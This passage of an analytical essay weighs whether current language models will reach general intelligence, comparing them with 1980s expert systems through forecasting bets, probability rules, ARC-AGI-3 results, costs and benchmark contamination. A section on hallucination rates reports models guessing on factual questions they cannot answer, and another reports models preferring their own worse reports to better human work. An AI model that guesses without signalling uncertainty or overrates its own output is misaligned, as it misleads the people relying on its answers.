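- In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, challenged a claim that AI might well reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Two people took the bet. Matthew Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu in December.
- Early in 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared forecasts of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at about 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold standard in 2025.
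- In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Besiroglu, who was now on the optimistic side, that by 2030 no AI could write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* without help. Litt staked $750 against $250, which made sense only if he put the chance of losing below 25%. He conceded in August 2026, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports.

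Litt gave up before the event happened because new results from OpenAI convinced him it soon would. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, models were doing excellent work in what he called a fairly small part of mathematics, and their enormous knowledge made up for skills they still lacked.

These cases are not a random sample, since people retell dramatic concessions more often than quiet wins. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* also plays down the Olympiad result. The models solved the easy and medium problems, which earlier systems could often solve already, and failed on the one very hard problem. But that argument concerns how surprising the medal was in 2025, and both forecasters had thought it unlikely three years earlier.

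Sceptics have mostly been wrong about text, code and mathematics, where there are plenty of examples to learn from or a quick way to check an answer, while enthusiasts have mostly been wrong about self-driving cars, robots and general intelligence.

### From failures to a probability

One way to estimate from this record the chance that the next claim of general intelligence is right is to use a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The estimate is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures and no successes, it is 1/(n + 2). The rule follows from assuming at the start that every possible success rate is equally likely.

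| What counts as a case | Failures | Estimate for the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier leading approach (symbolic AI) | 1 | 1/3, or 33% |
| An earlier wave of hope (the perceptron, the first symbolic programs, the Fifth Generation, Cyc) | 4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| A dated claim (the ten in the first table) | 10 | 1/12, or 8% |
| An expired forecast in Armstrong and Sotala's data | 15 | 1/17, or 6% |

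The estimates draw on the same history but differ by a factor of more than five, mostly because they count different cases. Each choice of cases, known as a reference class, is open to dispute. If Muehlhauser is right that the 1980s boom was about narrow products, the Fifth Generation doesn't belong among the waves of hope, and the estimate rises to 20%. Four of the ten dated claims are about narrower abilities such as playing chess, and Minsky denied making another. Leaving out all five gives 14%.

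The rule also assumes that the cases are separate trials of the same kind, like tosses of one coin. Simon and Minsky were colleagues in a small field, with similar programs and similar reasons for hope, so their forecasts are closer to one failure than to several. An LLM trained on trillions of words is very different from a 1960s program, so its chances need not be the same. The rule also gives 50% when there are no past cases, which would have been an absurd estimate for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, and that starting assumption still largely determines the answer when there are only one or two cases.

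Counting years instead of claims avoids the argument about which claims to include. Seventy years have passed since the Dartmouth workshop without AGI, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, that it arrives in the next year, and a 1 − 71/81 chance, or about 12%, that it arrives in the next ten. Neither estimate accounts for how much faster AI has moved recently than in most of those seventy years.

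### The false-alarm objection

The number of failed forecasts doesn't show how close general intelligence is. If it ever arrives, every forecast of an earlier date will have failed, so one would expect a long run of failures whether it is two years away or a hundred. Similarly, mathematicians announced many wrong proofs of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, and nobody could tell from the number of wrong proofs whether a right one was near. The successful proof differed in that a computer had checked it.

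I think this objection is mostly right about the technology.

The failed predictions rule out the dates that have passed, but otherwise they are weak evidence about when a machine will achieve general intelligence. They are much better evidence about how reliable expert forecasts are. Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive at the time, and they sincerely made specific predictions that turned out to be wrong. Experts will evidently forecast general intelligence with confidence when it is still far off, so a confident expert forecast is weak evidence by itself.

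Bayes' rule, which speech recognisers use to weigh sentences, shows how much a prediction should change someone's estimate. The change depends on the starting estimate and on how much likelier people are to make the prediction if it is true than if it is false. Suppose the heads of AI companies would predict AGI within a few years 90% of the time when it was that close, and 60% of the time when it wasn't. They are then only 1.5 times as likely to make the prediction if it is true, so someone who had put the chance of AGI within a few years at 10% should raise it to about 14%.

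Better evidence has a bigger effect. Suppose 10 out of 100 such claims are true, and a test result turns up for half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, so it is five times as likely if a claim is true. The result turns up for 5 true claims and 9 false ones, so a claim that has it has a 5 in 14 chance of being true, or about 36%.

The starting estimate still matters. The same evidence would raise Laplace's estimates from 33% to 71%, from 17% to 50% and from 8% to 31%. But the quality of the evidence matters at least as much. Evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises a starting estimate of 10% to 18%, and evidence that is twenty times as likely raises it to 69%.

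The objection applies to doubters too, since someone who says every year that AGI won't arrive that year will be right until it does. Marcus was right to doubt Musk's 2025 date, but that is as weak a guide to 2029 as Simon's failed prediction. Marcus's record on particular tasks would be more informative, and the Brundage bet will add ten results to it at once.

Much of the current argument is about how strong the new evidence is. After OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or it might be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that works in a subject where a computer can check the answers but has no wider use. He complained that OpenAI had published too little about its method and failure rate for anyone to tell which. In November,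 Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called that proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months.

His point about guidance is a good reason not to treat the proof as a demonstration of AGI. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the proof as evidence that AGI is closer, since a system on the way to general intelligence would probably also need human help at first. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a system that was good at mathematics and little else would be to produce such a proof.

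## Whether current systems share the faults of expert systems

How much we can learn about general intelligence from a new result depends partly on whether the system behind it shares the weaknesses that limited expert systems. According to Senator, expert systems were unreliable outside their range, lacked common sense, could not learn, handled incomplete or uncertain information badly, and cost a lot to build and maintain. The leading models of 2026 still have some of these faults, mostly in a different form.

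### Failure outside their range

An expert system could give absurd answers to problems just outside its rules, as the programs for diagnosing network faults showed. The best current measure of this weakness is probably ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026. At each step the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment.

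A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs. About 500 members of the public tried the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level of every game in no more actions than that median (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*).

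When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best verified score was 0.51%. The newer GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic scored 0.43% and 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, and its GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 79% according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%, from the results ARC Prize published on 4 December.

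Doing well on the earlier ARC puzzles did not guarantee doing well on the games. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model and month (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
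| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

GPT-5.6 could solve nine in ten of the older puzzles but made almost no progress on the games, which looks a lot like the brittleness of expert systems. But OpenAI's next major model, less than two months later, could play most of the games. DEC took much longer to extend XCON to new kinds of computer, and did it by writing more rules. It is unclear how much of OpenAI's improvement came from training on similar games, which would make it weaker evidence of general ability.

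A model's score also depends on how ARC Prize runs it. Under the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Under the adapted setup, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, using features its developer provides.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
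| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI had complained about this in July, when its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* blamed GPT-5.6's poor result partly on software that threw away the model's reasoning and cut off the start of long conversations. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and customers use them that way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such settings so that companies can be compared fairly. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

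Both setups are reasonable. The standard one is better for comparing companies, but the adapted one is better for judging what a system can do, because letting a system keep its own reasoning is a general feature and gives no hints about the games. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra wrote down each game's objects and rules in a compact notation that it made up as it went along. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards and moving patrols, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols' movements, and check those predictions against what happened. These are symbolic rules like those in MYCIN, except that Astra wrote them instead of people.

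The games are still a narrow kind of unfamiliar problem. As ARC Prize points out, their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. A new manager can't rely on any of these conditions.

### Common sense

Expert systems lacked common sense because nobody had written it down for them. Lenat tried to do this with Cyc. LLMs pick up most everyday facts from text, so missing facts are not their usual problem.

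Current systems' lapses are harder to predict than those of expert systems. Nguyen uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that are better than any person at some things and fail at very simple ones. His examples include claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and getting confused when someone reverses the order of words. Errors like these became well known with models from 2023 and 2024, and they don't show how often the newest models go wrong.

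Testing a model is different from interviewing a person. People generally progress smoothly from beginner to expert, so an employer can assume that someone who does research in mathematics can compare two decimals, but the same assumption is not safe for a model.

Practical judgement is a harder test of common sense than everyday facts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models performed on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch graded the models' work by the standard it applies to people. No model met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

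On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Cyc's 30 million assertions would not have helped much with this. Good researchers know which findings readers will care about, but they usually can't state a rule for it. People found this kind of knowledge the hardest to put into expert systems, and models seem to have learned only part of it from examples.

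Epoch is one small organisation with its own standards, and an average of 82% suggests that some of the work came close. But these are tasks that somebody needed done, so the result is hard to dismiss as a quirk of an artificial test.

### Learning after release

An expert system learned nothing from use, though when someone corrected a rule, the correction did at least stay in the system.

Most LLMs don't change their weights in use either. Retraining them is risky because a network that learns new material tends to lose older skills. Nguyen counts this "catastrophic" forgetting among the few things researchers can reliably predict about deep learning. Developers mostly deal with it by releasing new versions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

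A model can learn a good deal within a task, however, by keeping notes. Frieder (2026) describes a system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that learned the ARC-AGI-3 games this way, without training any weights on them:

1. The model forms a guess about a game's rules and tests it with a few actions.
2. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files.
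3. When its context window fills up, it carries on from the files.

The system ran an open-source model for nine hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet connection, and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder credits the score to a combination of many choices, including some reinforcement learning before the games began.

The files are in effect a small knowledge base, and the model acquires the knowledge itself. This removes the knowledge acquisition bottleneck for a game, but it is much less clear that it would work for a job. A game lasts hours and has a few rules that never change, while an employee's knowledge of a company builds up over years and keeps going out of date. A file of thousands of notes, some of them obsolete, could have the same problems as XCON's rules, with each addition affecting the others in ways nobody expected.

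ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether this would happen. Sutton's objection that models stop learning once they are in use has therefore weakened somewhat for short tasks and very little for long ones.

### Handling uncertainty

MYCIN's certainty factors were a poor substitute for probabilities, but a doctor could see them and trace each one to a rule. An LLM calculates a probability for every token, which differs from the probability that a statement is true, so a false sentence can consist of very likely words. If a user asks how sure the model is, it generates the answer token by token, like any other text.

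Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures one part of the problem with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, another of the firm's posts, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

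The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a model with a much worse rate can still give slightly fewer wrong answers. For example, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 59% of the other ten wrongly gives about six wrong answers. One that answers 40 correctly and 11% of the other 60 wrongly gives about seven. The first model also gets a larger share of its answers right. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

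Even so, a range from 4% to 59% suggests that frequent guessing results from how developers train a model and isn't built into LLMs. A low rate doesn't seem to require a weak model either, since Gemini 4 Argon also scored 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

These questions all have known answers, but professional work often involves questions that don't, and the evidence there is less encouraging. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that can't detect when its own report is the worse one won't ask for help when it should, so a person still has to check everything it produces.

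### The cost of building and upkeep

Each customer of an expert system paid to collect its own rules and keep them up to date. An LLM's developer trains a model once and spreads the enormous cost across millions of customers.

A small job can cost a customer very little. Mowshowitz gives Fable 5.2's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading 100,000 tokens of contracts and writing a 5,000-token summary would cost $1 ($0.80 for input and $0.20 for output), not counting any extra tokens the model uses to reason.

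Long jobs, however, can be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's run on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost $26,098 under the standard setup, and its best result under the adapted setup cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $17.78 per completed game. For $18,817, it could have paid people for more than 1,000 completed games.

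In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, and they expect AI's effects to become more concentrated in a few valuable fields. If so, cost will limit how widely the best models spread even if they keep improving, much as the price of a Lisp machine did.

Customers no longer maintain rules, but they can't correct individual errors in the model either. They have to work around mistakes with instructions and checks, then test these again when the developer replaces the model. They depend on the developer for any other fix.

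### One program tested in many fields

MYCIN and XCON did well in their trials, but those results were little evidence of how well expert systems would do at other jobs, because another job would have needed new rules and another team to write them.

Today a single model is tested in dozens of subjects. Kan and colleagues' benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Kan and colleagues also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at software engineering, although it led GDPx overall.

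These are differences between strong performances, whereas an expert system would have scored nothing outside its own field. This is the main reason to treat the 1980s as a weak guide to what LLMs can do. Feigenbaum had to argue that what worked for infections would work in other fields, but anyone can now look up how the same model performs in them.

Though there are many tests, they are not fully independent, because almost all of them involve work on a computer with an answer that someone can grade. Passing 20 of them is weaker evidence about a different kind of work, such as negotiating with a supplier or running a team, than about similar work. Kan and colleagues also chose their 11 fields because they expect AI to matter most there, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate.

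Epoch's own results show that an index can miss large differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the index but 17 points apart on the work tasks. Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz. The phrase describes the evidence well but doesn't address whether the gaps will close.

### Why test scores can mislead

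A model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of programming. According to Epoch AI's page on the test, this was because some of the problems had been in models' training data and many of the tasks OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

Keeping the questions secret helps, which is why ARC Prize reports the best scores only on puzzles it has not published. But secrecy does not fully solve the problem. *ARC Prize 2025* found that models still reasoned best where they already had the relevant knowledge, and that this had created new forms of contamination. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on thousands of similar puzzles, without seeing the real ones.

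People can also fit the software around a model to the test. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026, when the best verified score on the unpublished ones was 7.78%. They did not change the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Their software made the models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. However, they ran the cheaper model first, tried the stronger one on any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. The result shows that the models had much more ability than the official score suggested. Because anybody can study the public games, it does not show how well the same software would do on games its designers had never seen.

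High benchmark scores also often fail to carry over to jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do. Developers sometimes train models for the test. Real work also requires finding the relevant background, which benchmarks usually supply.

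*Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), introduced a test that comes closer to real work. It uses projects that people had paid freelancers to do, and the score is how often an AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. The best AI agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

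This is a very large gain in thirteen months on work that customers had bought, and it is evidence against the idea that models improve only at artificial tests. Epoch found that no model met its standard on any task, but it tested a different kind of work. A freelance project comes with a brief and ends when the customer has the product, whereas Epoch's staff have to know what the organisation has already done and what its readers need. Models may therefore take over separate pieces of work long before they can fill the jobs that include them.

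### Results that would help to settle the question

The claim in dispute needs a fixed meaning before any result can count for or against it. A fair version is that neural networks trained on text and then on practice tasks, with ordinary tools such as a code interpreter, will be able to do most intellectual work that people do. A system that also kept updating its weights while in use would be harder to classify. Sutton would call it a different approach, and many supporters of scaling would call it an improved LLM. Both sides should say which it is before anyone builds one.

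More mathematical proofs would do little to settle the question, since even many sceptics now expect them. A fall in AI companies' share prices would be equally weak evidence, because it could happen whether or not the method works.

A new kind of test would be more informative, provided people look at the scores of models completed before the test existed, under the standard setup. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether a system can come up with new ideas. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, models completed before it scored under 1%, although the best of them could already solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. If such models scored around 50% on ARC-AGI-4 at launch, that would be strong evidence that their ability now extends to unfamiliar kinds of problem. If scores were near zero again and then rose within months, developers would still be repairing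 each weakness after somebody had found it. They might reach general intelligence that way, but only if there were eventually no new weaknesses to find.

Testing whether a model can learn on the job needs a much longer trial. An employer could give a model and a new employee the same job for a year, let the model keep notes, and count how often each repeated a mistake that someone had already corrected. If the model's repeated mistakes declined as fast as the employee's, without a new version from the developer, notes would be an adequate substitute for changing weights. If the model improved only when the developer released a new version, the objection from Sutton and others would stand.

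Researchers could also extend Epoch's method to many employers, using tasks where only an experienced person can judge the quality of the work. Models that met the standard for staff in most of these jobs would come close to proving the claim. If models kept improving at mathematics and programming for several years but barely improved at this kind of work, that would count against it.

The amount of human work behind each new skill may matter most for the comparison with the 1980s. If every field needs its own large supply of practice problems and expert grading, the knowledge acquisition bottleneck has returned in a new form, and general intelligence would have to be built one occupation at a time, as Feigenbaum's followers tried to do. If a model reaches a professional standard in fields for which nobody prepared special training, it has done something no expert system did. Outsiders can't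 currently check this because they don't know which fields a developer trained the model for.
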